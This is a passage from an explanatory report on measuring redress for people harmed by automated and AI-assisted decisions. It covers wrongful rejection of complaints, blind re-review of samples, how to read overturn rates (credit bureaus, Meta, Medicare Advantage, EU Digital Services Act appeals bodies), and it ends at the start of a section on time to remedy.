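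Many victims don't get as far as deciding whether to complain. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in Britain, Australia and New Zealand in which only a third of victims were confident they knew where to find support. In a school survey summarised by Indicator, about 60% of teachers and students said their school had not communicated its procedures for deepfake nudes. Publicity can help these people, but it does much less for someone who knows where the form is and is ashamed to use it, so the first two shares are separate in the formula.

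These findings don't apply well to other AI harms. The first share could be far lower for people defamed by a chatbot. People whose benefits stop have less reason to be embarrassed, but they may not know that the decision was wrong.

### Working with a range

A deployer cannot know exactly how many people its outputs have harmed, but a rough estimate is enough to make the remedy rate useful for most purposes. Suppose the estimates for the invented platform run from 5,000 to 20,000 harmed people. With 432 lasting remedies, the rate is between 2.2% and 8.6%. The estimates differ by a factor of four, but even the higher rate is far below 50%.

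The rate also can't be above 43.2%, whatever the surveys find, because the platform's own files already contain valid complaints from 1,000 people. A 50% rate would mean that only 864 people were harmed. A deployer that considers an outside estimate too high can sample its own outputs and publish the result.

Measuring a trend takes even less precision, as long as the method stays fixed. Suppose a yearly sample always finds 60% of the people harmed. If it finds 6,000 people each year while lasting remedies rise from 432 to 864, the calculated rate goes from 7.2% to 14.4%. Both figures are too high, but the rate did double. The sample has to cover enough days to even out daily swings. Fontana and colleagues found that the daily share of abusive images was mostly in the low single digits but once exceeded 6%.

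Comparing different studies is much riskier. A 2019 survey of people aged 16 to 64 in Britain, New Zealand and Australia, which Sippy and colleagues cite, found that 14.1% had experienced abuse involving deepfakes or other digitally altered images. RMIT's 2026 figure is 7%, but it covers only AI-generated images and a partly different set of countries. Reading the two figures as a trend would suggest that the abuse had halved, even though the tools for it had become cheaper and easier to use.

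## Finding valid complaints that were wrongly rejected

A deployer can only estimate how many people it has harmed, but it has a file on almost everyone who complained. It can therefore measure the third share in the formula, the share of valid complaints upheld, fairly precisely. The wrongful rejection rate is the remaining share of valid complaints, which the deployer refuses or closes without a remedy. Complaint statistics don't distinguish correct rejections from wrong ones, so someone has to review the cases again, and it helps to know where valid complaints tend to get lost.

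### Where a pipeline loses valid complaints

Large operators often pass complaints through several automated steps before an employee sees them, if one ever does. The best-documented example predates current AI. Three US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, used fixed rules to screen complaints about errors in their files, which cover more than 200 million people. Their regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), analysed the results.

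A form check refuses a submission with a missing or malformed field. If the form requires a web address, it shuts out someone whom a chatbot defamed in a private conversation, because the chatbot's answer has no address. The CFPB made a similar mistake in its own complaint system. According to its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022), it at first forwarded certain complaints only if the person could give the tracking number of an earlier dispute, then dropped the rule after finding it too strict. It has since added a requirement that people have disputed the error with the credit bureau more than 45 days earlier, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. A refused form usually gets no case number, so the only traces are error messages and half-completed forms in the web server's records.

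An identity check compares the claimant with a person or account on record, so someone with a valid complaint can fail it because she has moved or changed her name. ProPublica (2026) describes Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant whose credit report wrongly included her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. When she sent TransUnion another dispute by certified mail, it replied with a postcard saying it believed the request had not come from her. When a valid complaint fails an identity check, the complaint log typically shows a failed match, a request for documents and no further entries.

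Duplicate matching merges or rejects complaints that resemble earlier ones. This saves work when one person presses a button five times. But the credit bureaus treated resemblance as a sign that a credit repair firm, which charges people to dispute entries, had written the complaint. One standard reply cited 20 or more similar complaints within 45 days. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023) notes that the screens also caught people who had copied the regulators' own sample letters. Victims who use a helpline's template could fail the same test. Keller, the physiotherapist in the invented directory case, could also fail it because her second complaint concerned the same sentence as her first. The log should contain a link to the earlier case. A link is suspicious if it points to a case that closed before the new complaint arrived, or to a case about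 a different person.

Classification assigns a complaint to a category and compares it with the operator's policy. Keller's complaint went into the queue for disputed customer reviews. Even a correctly sorted complaint fails if the policy doesn't cover the harm. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints the news agency's investigation of internal Meta documents, gives an example. Singapore police sent Meta 146 scams aimed at users there, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The others, including promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation. The useful traces from classification are the category, the software's confidence score and the version of the policy.

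A templated reply may not reject a complaint, but a claimant who can't tell what was missing is likely to give up. When the credit bureaus suspected that a third party was involved in a complaint, their replies did not identify which criterion the complaint had met. Repeated text is the easiest sign to search for. The CFPB counted a reply as a template if the identical text had been sent more than 5,000 times. By that test, Experian sent templates in reply to nearly 44% of the complaints that the CFPB could tell came from unique sources.

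Automatic closure ends a case when a timer runs out or another department takes it over. Equifax and TransUnion closed complaints when they forwarded them to their dispute departments, before any investigation had finished, so the CFPB never learned the results. Before March 2020, Equifax and Experian took more than three weeks on average to close a complaint. By the middle of that year, all three credit bureaus took under ten days, which would look like an improvement on a chart of response times. In a log, the signs of automatic closure are a system account listed as closing the case, unopened attachments, and many cases closed after exactly the same number of days.

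The closure code can be wrong. In a set of 8,693 complaints from July 2022, Equifax recorded relief (the CFPB's word for a remedy) in only 53, but the text of 4,415 of its replies suggested that it had changed the person's report. A researcher should therefore check what happened to the disputed output and ignore the code.

### Scam reports at Meta

The Reuters investigation published on 6 November 2025 gives an unusually direct figure for wrongful rejection. In a 2023 document, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or incorrectly rejected 96% of these. Staff hoped to dismiss no more than 75% of valid reports in future.

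The 96% estimate covers reports of scam messages, not reports of the scam advertisements that take up most of the article. It combines reports that nobody answered with reports that Meta rejected. The article does not say how many of the rejections came from software, how many of the scams used AI, or how staff decided that a report was valid. The estimate comes from people who could see the reports, although a safety team may have wanted to argue for more resources.

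Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams" and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The article includes no response from Meta to the 96% figure. The 58% drop concerns ads, and it is hard to interpret because people also report less once they learn that reporting achieves nothing.

Ignoring reports can harm people other than the claimant. Hackers took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She estimates that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports. About a month in, a former colleague told her he had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had lost money by the time Meta took the account offline.

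### Credit report complaints in the United States

The CFPB's figures cover complaints from people who say their credit file is wrong and who appear to have already disputed it with the credit bureau. In 2021 the three credit bureaus reported relief in under 2% of these complaints, down from nearly 25% in 2019. In an earlier and much smaller programme between 2004 and 2007, they resolved 10,600 of about 17,000 disputed items as the consumer asked.

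A low success rate doesn't prove that complaints were wrongly rejected, since they may have been invalid. The industry's trade association called many of them "bogus", and a study the bureaus commissioned found shared language in nearly half of them.

The bureaus relaxed their screens in 2022, after the CFPB criticised them. The CFPB could then test the industry's explanation. It compared only complaints answered individually by employees who had worked at the bureaus in both periods. If the strict screens had mostly removed baseless complaints, those that got past them should have succeeded more often than later complaints. The bureaus gave relief in 14% of the compared complaints under the strict screens and in more than 56% afterwards. Nearly 24,000 people whom the strict screens had blocked also obtained relief, though some may have been complaining about something new.

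Part of the rise may have other causes. The bureaus were under pressure from their regulator, and in 2022 they changed how they report medical debts. So we can't take 56% as the share of complaints that were valid, but the screens very probably blocked many valid ones.

The improvement did not last at Experian or TransUnion. ProPublica found that Experian's relief rate fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to under 1% in 2025, and that TransUnion was giving relief about half as often by October 2025. Equifax, which had agreed to a binding order on its dispute handling in January 2025, showed no similar decline. Both declines coincided with deep cuts to the CFPB under the Trump administration. The companies replied that many complaints are illegitimate, and TransUnion said it now redirects third-party complaints with too little documentation to an internal channel.

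The CFPB, under its new leadership, disputes how much its own data can show. It says that credit reporting complaints rose from more than 150,000 in 2019 to over five million in 2025, partly because credit repair firms and AI tools file on people's behalf, and that companies had applied the code for relief differently. The number of complaints that the three bureaus closed with non-monetary relief also rose, from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. The success rate would fall if many more weak complaints came in or if a new screen blocked valid ones, and only re-examining the rejected complaints can distinguish these causes.

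### What the law asks of automated handling

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act is one of two EU rules that limit how far an operator can leave complaints to software. It covers complaints about a platform's moderation decisions, including a decision not to act on someone's report. Paragraph 6, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints, bars platforms from deciding these complaints by software alone and requires suitably qualified employees to oversee the decisions. Software may still reject the original report, so the person who made it gets human oversight only by complaining again, and many won't. The paragraph also sets no limit on how many decisions one employee may supervise.

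Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies beyond platforms. It restricts decisions, such as refusing credit, that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's explicit consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 helps Keller much less, because a false sentence in a profile is not obviously a decision about her.

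Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed weakening it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the change was missing from a draft of the member states' first compromise text. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the package now goes to negotiations between the EU institutions. The existing article applies until those finish.

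### Whether human review changes the result

Both laws rely on people to catch errors that software misses. The credit bureau comparison is the closest thing to a large test of this, and results did change when fewer complaints were refused automatically. But it doesn't directly test human judgement, because employees handled the remaining complaints in both periods.

A review can simply confirm the original record without weighing the evidence against it. All three bureaus told Sheppard that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents she sent to dispute it. According to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items in 2021, which is about 222,000 items per worker, or nearly 900 each working day. Nobody can weigh evidence at that pace, so software or the lender's own data probably settled most of them. TransUnion says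 it has since added staff.

An operator can test whether its reviewers copy the software's verdict by showing the verdict to a random half of them and hiding it from the others. If the first group upholds 10% of the complaints that the software rejected and the second upholds 45%, the reviewers who see the verdict are mostly copying it. Logs can provide a warning sign with less work. If employees decide cases in a few seconds and almost never depart from the software's proposal, the operator is meeting the law's requirement for a human reviewer in name only.

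### Blind re-review of a random sample

The main way to measure wrongful rejection is to draw rejected complaints at random and have someone decide them again without knowing the first decision. The sample has to come from all complaints that the operator received and did not remedy within a fixed period, such as 60 days, because a sample of cases marked "rejected" would miss those the operator ignored. Like the sample of benefit refusals, this sample must also include people who never appealed.

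The invented platform from the previous section received 1,000 valid complaints in a year. Suppose that 500 invalid ones arrived as well, and that it upheld 640 of the 1,500 and rejected 860. The platform does not know which complaints were valid. It draws 200 of the 860 rejections, and independent reviewers find that 93 of them, or 46.5%, were valid. Applied to all the rejections, that gives:

860 × 93 ÷ 200 ≈ 400 valid complaints rejected

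The margin of error from chance is 1.96 × √(0.465 × 0.535 ÷ 200), or about seven percentage points, so the true number is probably between 340 and 460. (Correcting for the fact that the sample covers almost a quarter of the rejections would narrow the range slightly.)

The platform also needs to know how many of the 640 upheld complaints were valid, because some may be wrongful grants, such as removing a lawful photograph or deleting a true statement. It draws 160 of them and the reviewers find ten invalid, which suggests about 40 in all. The completed picture is:

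| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| Rejected | 400 | 460 | 860 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

The platform wrongly rejected 400 of 1,000 valid complaints, a wrongful rejection rate of 40%, with a range of roughly 36% to 43% based on the sample of rejections. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of all complaints that were wrongly rejected, which is 27% (400 of 1,500), and the share of rejections that were wrong, which is 46.5%. A flood of invalid complaints would lower both of those percentages without helping anyone who was harmed, but the 40% would stay the same.

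Wrongful grants should be measured separately, because a platform that upheld every complaint would have a wrongful rejection rate of zero. Here, the platform upheld 40 of 500 invalid complaints, a wrongful grant rate of 8%.

The workload is manageable. If two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every case, reviewing 200 rejections takes about 133 hours in total. The margin of error depends mainly on the sample size, so a platform with 100,000 rejections a week would also get a margin of about seven percentage points from 200 cases.

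A larger sample can show which step does the damage. Suppose the platform draws about 100 rejections from each step that leaves a case file, and applies the share found valid to all the rejections at that step:

| Step that ended the case | Rejections | Share found valid | Valid complaints lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 95 | 60% | 57 |
| Duplicate matching | 150 | 54% | 81 |
| Classification against policy | 400 | 30% | 120 |
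| Automatic closure | 215 | 66% | 142 |
| Total | 860 | 46.5% | 400 |

The platform should repair automatic closure first because it loses the most valid complaints, even though classification rejects more complaints overall. The table leaves out form checks because a refused form never becomes a case. To find valid complaints lost at this stage, the platform has to search its web records or file test complaints.

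### Who reviews, and what they do when they disagree

The reviewers should not be the employees who made the decisions, or report to the manager whose figures depend on those decisions. An outside body is best, though a separate internal team can work if outsiders check some of its cases. The operator removes the original decision, the reply, the software's score and the queue name from each file, and mixes in upheld complaints so that reviewers can't assume every case was rejected. Reviewers also need the content as it stood when the person complained, so the operator has to save a copy then.

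The measured rate of wrongful rejections depends as much on the standard reviewers apply as on who the reviewers are. If reviewers had applied Meta's policy to the 146 scams from Singapore, they would have confirmed that 77% did not break it, and the wrongful rejection rate would have looked low. It is better for reviewers to record both whether the operator followed its own rules and whether the claimant should have received a remedy under the law and on the full facts. A large gap between the two means the policy needs changing, and retraining staff to apply it more faithfully would not help.

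Reviewers will disagree, particularly over consent, satire and statements that are misleading without being false, so two should judge each case separately and a third should decide where they differ. Suppose the first two agree that 80 of the 200 rejected complaints are valid and 94 are invalid, and they split on the other 26. The third finds 13 of those valid, which gives the 93 valid complaints.

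The two reviewers agreed in 87% of cases, but they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If each reviewer found 93 cases valid, chance alone would produce agreement about 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The operator should publish kappa and the number of split cases, because the estimate depends on how those cases are counted. Counting all 26 as invalid would give 344 wrongful rejections, and counting them all as valid would give 456. That range is almost as wide as the one from sampling.

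### Complaints closed for no reply or missing evidence

Some complaints end because the claimant did not answer a question or send a document. The file may then contain too little for any reviewer to judge whether the complaint was valid. Leaving such cases out or counting them as invalid rewards an operator for asking for more paperwork.

Suppose that 50 of the 200 sampled rejections ended this way, and that the reviewers found 60 of the other 150 complaints valid. If the platform counted all 50 as invalid, it would estimate 258 wrongful rejections and a wrongful rejection rate of 30%. Instead, the reviewers try to contact the 50 people and reach 40, of whom 33 had valid complaints. This brings the number of valid complaints in the sample to 93 and the rate back to 40%. The complaints of the ten people they could not reach count as invalid, so the estimate may be too low. If all ten were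 valid, the rate would be about 42%.

The reviewers should also record why the evidence was missing. The request may have gone to an old address or demanded a document that the person could not get. Sometimes the operator could have found the answer itself, as the directory could have by looking up Keller's licence in the public register. In other cases the claimant ignored a clear and reasonable request. If such a complaint was valid, it still belongs in the wrongful rejection rate, but the operator can fairly report it on a separate line, because better handling might not have changed the outcome.

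## Interpreting appeal and overturn rates

An overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses. Operators, regulators and journalists usually quote this figure because any appeals process produces it, without the extra staff and money that blind re-review of a random sample requires. The rate covers only decisions that somebody appealed, and it depends on the reviewer as much as on the original decision-maker. A high rate therefore does not prove that the first decisions were bad, though people tend to read it that way.

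### One error rate, many overturn rates

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 benefit applications and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong, an error rate of 10%. Its overturn rate is:

overturn rate = (wrong refusals reversed + correct refusals reversed) ÷ all refusals appealed

The error rate is the same in every row of this table. In the first three rows the reviewer is always right.

| Situation | Wrong refusals appealed | Correct refusals appealed | Reversed | Overturn rate |
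|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only people with good cases appeal | 200 | 45 | 200 | 82% |
| Everyone is equally likely to appeal | 200 | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| Appealing is easy | 400 | 900 | 400 | 31% |
| Appealing is easy and the reviewer is lenient | 400 | 900 | 850 | 65% |
| Appealing is easy and the reviewer defers to colleagues | 400 | 900 | 100 | 8% |

The overturn rate matches the error rate only when appeals are unrelated to merit and the reviewer makes no mistakes. An 82% rate can come from claimants who appeal mainly when they were wrongly refused, and a 65% rate from a reviewer who reverses half of the correct refusals. The agency with the deferential reviewer has the best-looking figure in the table, but it leaves 900 of the 1,000 wrongly refused people without a remedy.

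The number of reversals is more informative than the rate. If the reviewer is reliable, 200 reversals mean that at least 200 refusals were wrong. The rate is useful for tracking one organisation over time if the same kinds of people appeal and the reviewer keeps the same standard. If the agency in the third row halved its errors to 500, its overturn rate would fall from 31% to 17%.

### Denied treatment in Medicare Advantage

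Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people. They often require approval before a treatment. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reports that in recent years patients and their doctors have appealed about one in nine denials, and insurers have reversed about four in five of the denials appealed.

For every 900 denials there are about 100 appeals and 80 reversals. Insurers reverse 80% of appealed denials, but only 9% of all denials. Nobody reviews the other 800, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. Appealed denials probably include more mistakes than the rest, because doctors are more likely to push for an appeal when they are sure of the case. But many patients with good cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can.

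A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. For example, a doctor may have left a test result out of the original request and sent it with the appeal.

How much AI contributes to these denials is largely unknown. Insurers use software to assess care needs, but the totals they report to the government don't show which denials involved it, so nobody can compare the overturn rates of denials made with and without AI. In a 2023 lawsuit, families of deceased patients alleged that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, relied on a tool with a 90% error rate. The tool, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The 90% was the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint said that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials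 that provide no evidence about the tool's accuracy. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

### Internal appeals under the Digital Services Act

The largest published overturn figure comes from the European Commission, which reviewed the first two years of the Digital Services Act in February 2026. Users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). These include decisions to remove posts, suspend accounts and reduce visibility. Platforms make many such decisions with automated tools, but the total does not separate those from decisions by employees.

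Fifty million reversals are far more redress than any outside body could provide, and they show that platforms make a very large number of mistakes. The 30% overturn rate is much harder to interpret. It covers only contested decisions, so it is not the error rate of moderation as a whole. The 115 million decisions that platforms did not reverse were not necessarily right either, since each platform was judging its own work. Meta has promised to add a text box and attachments to its appeals, which should let reviewers find more mistakes, so its overturn rate could rise without its moderation getting any worse.

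Over the same period, Pingen reports, out-of-court dispute settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases, or one for roughly every 90,000 internal complaints. They overturned the original decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People who take a complaint this far are unusually persistent and often well informed, so the gap between 30% and 52% may be due as much to who the claimants are as to the reviewers' independence. The 1,800 is also far below the number of cases that one body alone reports deciding in a year, so the Commission's count must use a narrower period or definition.

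### Appeals Centre Europe

The Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe took disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube from April 2025 to March 2026. It handles AI and non-AI cases together and sorts them by policy area, such as hate speech or fraud. During that year it did not accept disputes about impersonation, which shut out some people depicted in deepfakes.

According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, the Centre first checks that a dispute falls within its scope and contains enough information. It then asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't supply it within 30 days, reviewers can follow the user's link to material that is still online. If they can't see the content, the Centre may make a default decision, which is a ruling for the claimant because the platform did not supply the material. When they can see the content, reviewers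 decide whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions it makes on human rights grounds. They do not decide whether the content was legal.

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. It made these decisions by the end of March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
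| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |
| Total | 10,285 | |

A decision took 65 days on average. That is the time to a ruling, which the platform can ignore, and not to a remedy.

The same table gives two overturn rates. Reviewers disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of the 2,907 cases they examined, or 59%. Counting default decisions as overturns gives 9,092 of 10,285, or 88%. The Centre uses 59% as its headline figure for the year, which is the better choice because it measures how often an independent reviewer who had seen the content thought the platform had broken its own rules. The 88% measures how often users received a favourable ruling. It rises when platforms withhold content, so a platform that sent nothing could have an overturn rate of 100% without anyone examining its decisions.

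Neither rate shows how many of the 10,285 original decisions were wrong. If the platforms had been right in every default case, the share would be 17%. If they had been wrong in every one, it would be 88%. The gap is so wide because the missing cases differ from the reviewed ones:

| Type of dispute | Decisions after review | Overturn rate after review | Default decisions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
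| Content left up after a report | 2,160 | 63% | 1,100 |
| Content removed | 590 | 52% | 1,200 |
| Account suspended | Under 150 | 35% | 5,000 |

Account suspensions have the lowest overturn rate, and they make up 44% of eligible disputes but only about 5% of reviewed decisions. Applying each dispute type's overturn rate to that type's default cases lowers the overall estimate to about 46%. This still assumes that the withheld cases resemble the reviewed ones, and a platform could send only the cases it expects to win. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes. The Centre says that platforms sometimes send only the text of the user's profile, or claim they can't find the content even though the user has supplied all the details the platforms agreed were necessary.

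The claimants are not typical users either. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes with reviewed content, or roughly a third. The Centre overturned the platform in 68% of their cases. About half of the reviewed decisions concern posts that platforms left up after someone had reported them as hate speech. In another batch, about racist comments on a football match, the Centre had reviewed 20 cases and overturned Meta in all of them. Organisations like these know the rules and pick clear violations, like the careful claimants in the first row of the benefits table. The 59% would probably be lower if randomly chosen users had filed the same number of complaints.

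Breaking the figures down by policy and by direction of error avoids some of this difficulty and shows patterns that a single average across all policies hides. Under the policies on restricted goods and services, the Centre overturned 65% of the removals it reviewed and none of the 19 decisions to leave content up. The samples are small, but the pattern suggests that platforms enforce these policies too strictly. The opposite problem appears with reported scams, where the Centre disagreed with 36 of 45 decisions to leave the material online.

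### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

A ruling helps the claimant only if the platform acts on it, and the Centre rarely knows whether that happens. It had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' disputes and knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented. The platforms had rejected the others or not responded. The Centre concludes that the violating content remains online in the vast majority of these cases.

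One case in the report certainly involved AI. A TikTok video showed a newsreader talking about Russian missiles, with an artificial voiceover and lip movements altered to match. International Media Support, a media development organisation, complained, and the Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content. The case counts as an overturned decision in the statistics, but the video was still up in mid-April 2026. Other claimants did get a remedy. For example, Meta restored a Czech photographer's blurred nude in March 2026, after the Centre found that it complied with Meta's rules.

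A better record comes from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin that routinely asks platforms what they did. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports the body's results for 2025. Some of the writers work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's growth, though some of their figures are unflattering.

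User Rights measures effectiveness in two ways. The first is the share of cases in which the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended. It was 64.9% overall, about 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. This share includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and the claimant got nothing. The second measure counts only claimants who got what they asked for, because the platform either conceded early or carried out a favourable ruling. That share was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms.

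The body's overturn rate does not reflect these differences. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. Where platforms should have supplied restricted content, 66% of the decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant. User Rights ruled for most complainants, but those who complained about Meta very rarely got the result they wanted.

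Early settlement also makes overturn rates harder to compare. Some bodies first pass the complaint to the platform and let it correct its own decision. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended this way, but the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Leaving these corrections out of the overturn rate would make a cooperative platform look worse, because the rate would then cover only the cases it disputed.

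### The November 2026 report

The Centre's latest figures cover October 2025 to September 2026, so half of the period overlaps with the previous report. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that the Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases whose content it could review. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the Centre initially judged more than 19,600 disputes eligible and reviewed the content in nearly 5,000 decisions. That is about one review for every four eligible disputes, so the 74% still excludes most of them.

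A shift in the mix of cases towards scams explains only a small part of the increase from 59%. Fraud and scams became the largest policy area among eligible disputes from April 2026, and the Centre found a violation in 86% of more than 1,000 cases in which platforms had left reported scams online. Removing about 1,000 such cases still leaves an overturn rate of about 71%. Platforms may also have made worse decisions, or claimants may have chosen their cases better. The Centre more than doubled its case review team, and new reviewers may apply a different standard. Publishing Cohen's kappa for agreement between old and new reviewers would help to rule that out.

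AI is more visible in these cases than in the earlier ones. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* describes a deepfake of a Moldovan economic expert promising viewers a 2,000% return, and an AI-generated woman on TikTok who claims to want a committed relationship in order to get money from people. So AI-made scams do reach the Centre, but the 86% covers all scams.

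The three reports published so far are easy to misread as a series:

| Period | Disputes received | Headline overturn rate | Default decisions included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to August 2025 | Nearly 10,000 | Over 75% | Yes |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | Over 24,000 | 59% | No |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 43,000 | 74% | No |

The initial drop in the headline rate comes at least partly from the change in definition, since the second report's rate would have been 88% with default decisions included. A reader who compared only the headline rates could therefore mistakenly conclude that platforms improved and then got worse again.

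Press coverage has also introduced errors. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) said platforms had more than three-quarters of their moderation decisions overturned, but the figure covered some 1,500 disputes and included default rulings. Haberler's Turkish headline, *ACE, ilk şikayette kaldırılmayan içeriklerin yüzde 74'ünü itirazla kaldırttı* (2026), says Appeals Centre Europe got platforms to take down 74% of the content they had refused to remove. The 74% also includes posts that platforms had wrongly removed, and the Centre can't order platforms to take content down. The Centre says it has poor visibility into whether platforms implement its decisions.

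Platforms' cooperation with the Centre varies as much as before. The Centre says Meta has become somewhat better at sharing content for suspended accounts. During the year, the Centre requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google, which owns YouTube, and received two.

### What the Commission's study covers

An external study for the European Commission, published on 13 November 2026, examined how the out-of-court system works in practice. The researchers did desk research and legal analysis, and consulted dispute bodies, platforms and national regulators. They concluded that the system is operating and developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical connections and good-faith cooperation.

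The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* identifies five problem areas: which decisions are eligible for review, how platforms and settlement bodies exchange case information, how platforms tell users about the bodies, what the bodies charge, and whether platforms carry out the rulings. Each affects who appears in the statistics or how much a favourable ruling helps the user. The study recommends common best practices and more transparency, but it does not assess whether any large platform complies with the law. The Commission has since opened an evaluation of the whole Digital Services Act, including internal complaints and out-of-court settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

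### The platforms' objections

Platforms dispute which cases the system covers. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the Digital Services Act, and some platforms argue that a suspension for repeatedly sharing possibly violating content cannot be reviewed under Article 21. The Centre rejects the argument about suspensions and says it is concerned about the one about comments. The limits are unclear even to the bodies. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible in 2025, around half of them because they fell outside Article 21. The Hungarian body turned away users whose accounts were suspended after a hack, because it could find no separate decision to challenge.

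Privacy is another objection. The last post from a suspended account may contain other people's personal data, and a platform needs a legal basis for giving it to an outside body. This concern is legitimate, but written agreements can deal with much of it. YouTube sent the Centre its first content after they had agreed on data sharing, though the two items out of 850 suggest that an agreement is not enough. Some of the delay is technical. A platform may keep the post, the decision and the account history in separate systems, and the Austrian body said the platforms' complicated sign-up process hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases.

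The objection most relevant to overturn rates concerns fees. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) report in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven certified bodies are free for users and that the platform pays whether it wins or loses. They argue that this rewards the number of cases rather than the quality of decisions. They write from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group whose members would pay less if fewer people complained, but their account of how the fees came about does not depend on that interest.

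The idea for the system drew on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in 2018 and 2019. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and platforms' decisions became more accurate when users could take disputes to an outside body. The body's rulings were binding. The claimant paid a fee high enough to matter, and the platform refunded it and paid the body only if the claim succeeded. These rules gave people with weak cases a reason not to file and platforms a reason to decide correctly.

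The final law kept neither condition. Lawmakers made the rulings non-binding because they feared that binding ones would privatise the courts. They also made the user's fee optional and nominal. Competition then removed the fee, since users can choose which dispute body to use and have no reason to pick one that charges. Appeals Centre Europe announced a fee of €5 but never collected it. The Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and the Hungarian one, which had charged about €10, stopped in March 2026 after its regulator's rules changed.

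If Sullivan and colleagues are right, free access should bring in weak complaints, and overturn rates should fall as the number of complaints grows. The Centre's rate rose while its disputes multiplied, which counts against their argument unless its reviewers became more lenient. A body that depends on a steady supply of claimants has a reason to be generous to them, and the incentive would be stronger if platforms paid only when they lost. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a new body that takes complaints about deepfakes and privacy breaches, says platforms will pay the costs of decisions that go against them. None of this shows that any body has favoured claimants in its rulings, and Sullivan and colleagues call for an empirical study.

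Like a difficult form, a fee would also keep out some people with good cases, so it could raise the overturn rate while helping fewer people. The Hungarian change could be used to measure whom a fee deters. If the fee had mainly deterred weak complaints, the share of complaints that the body upholds after a full review should fall after March 2026, while the number it upholds stays about the same. If the fee had deterred people with valid complaints, the number upheld should rise. Blind re-review of a sample of complaints from before and after the change would show whether the reviewers' standard had also changed.

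## Measuring time to remedy against legal deadlines

Wrongful rejection and overturn rates don't show how long people wait. A deepfake nude that stays online for three weeks can reach everyone at a victim's school, and a family whose benefits stop may miss the rent long before it wins an appeal. Time to remedy runs from the filing of a complaint until the remedy takes effect. Many legal deadlines and company statistics are based on a different interval, so an operator can meet its deadlines while the harm continues.

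### Where the clock starts, pauses and stops

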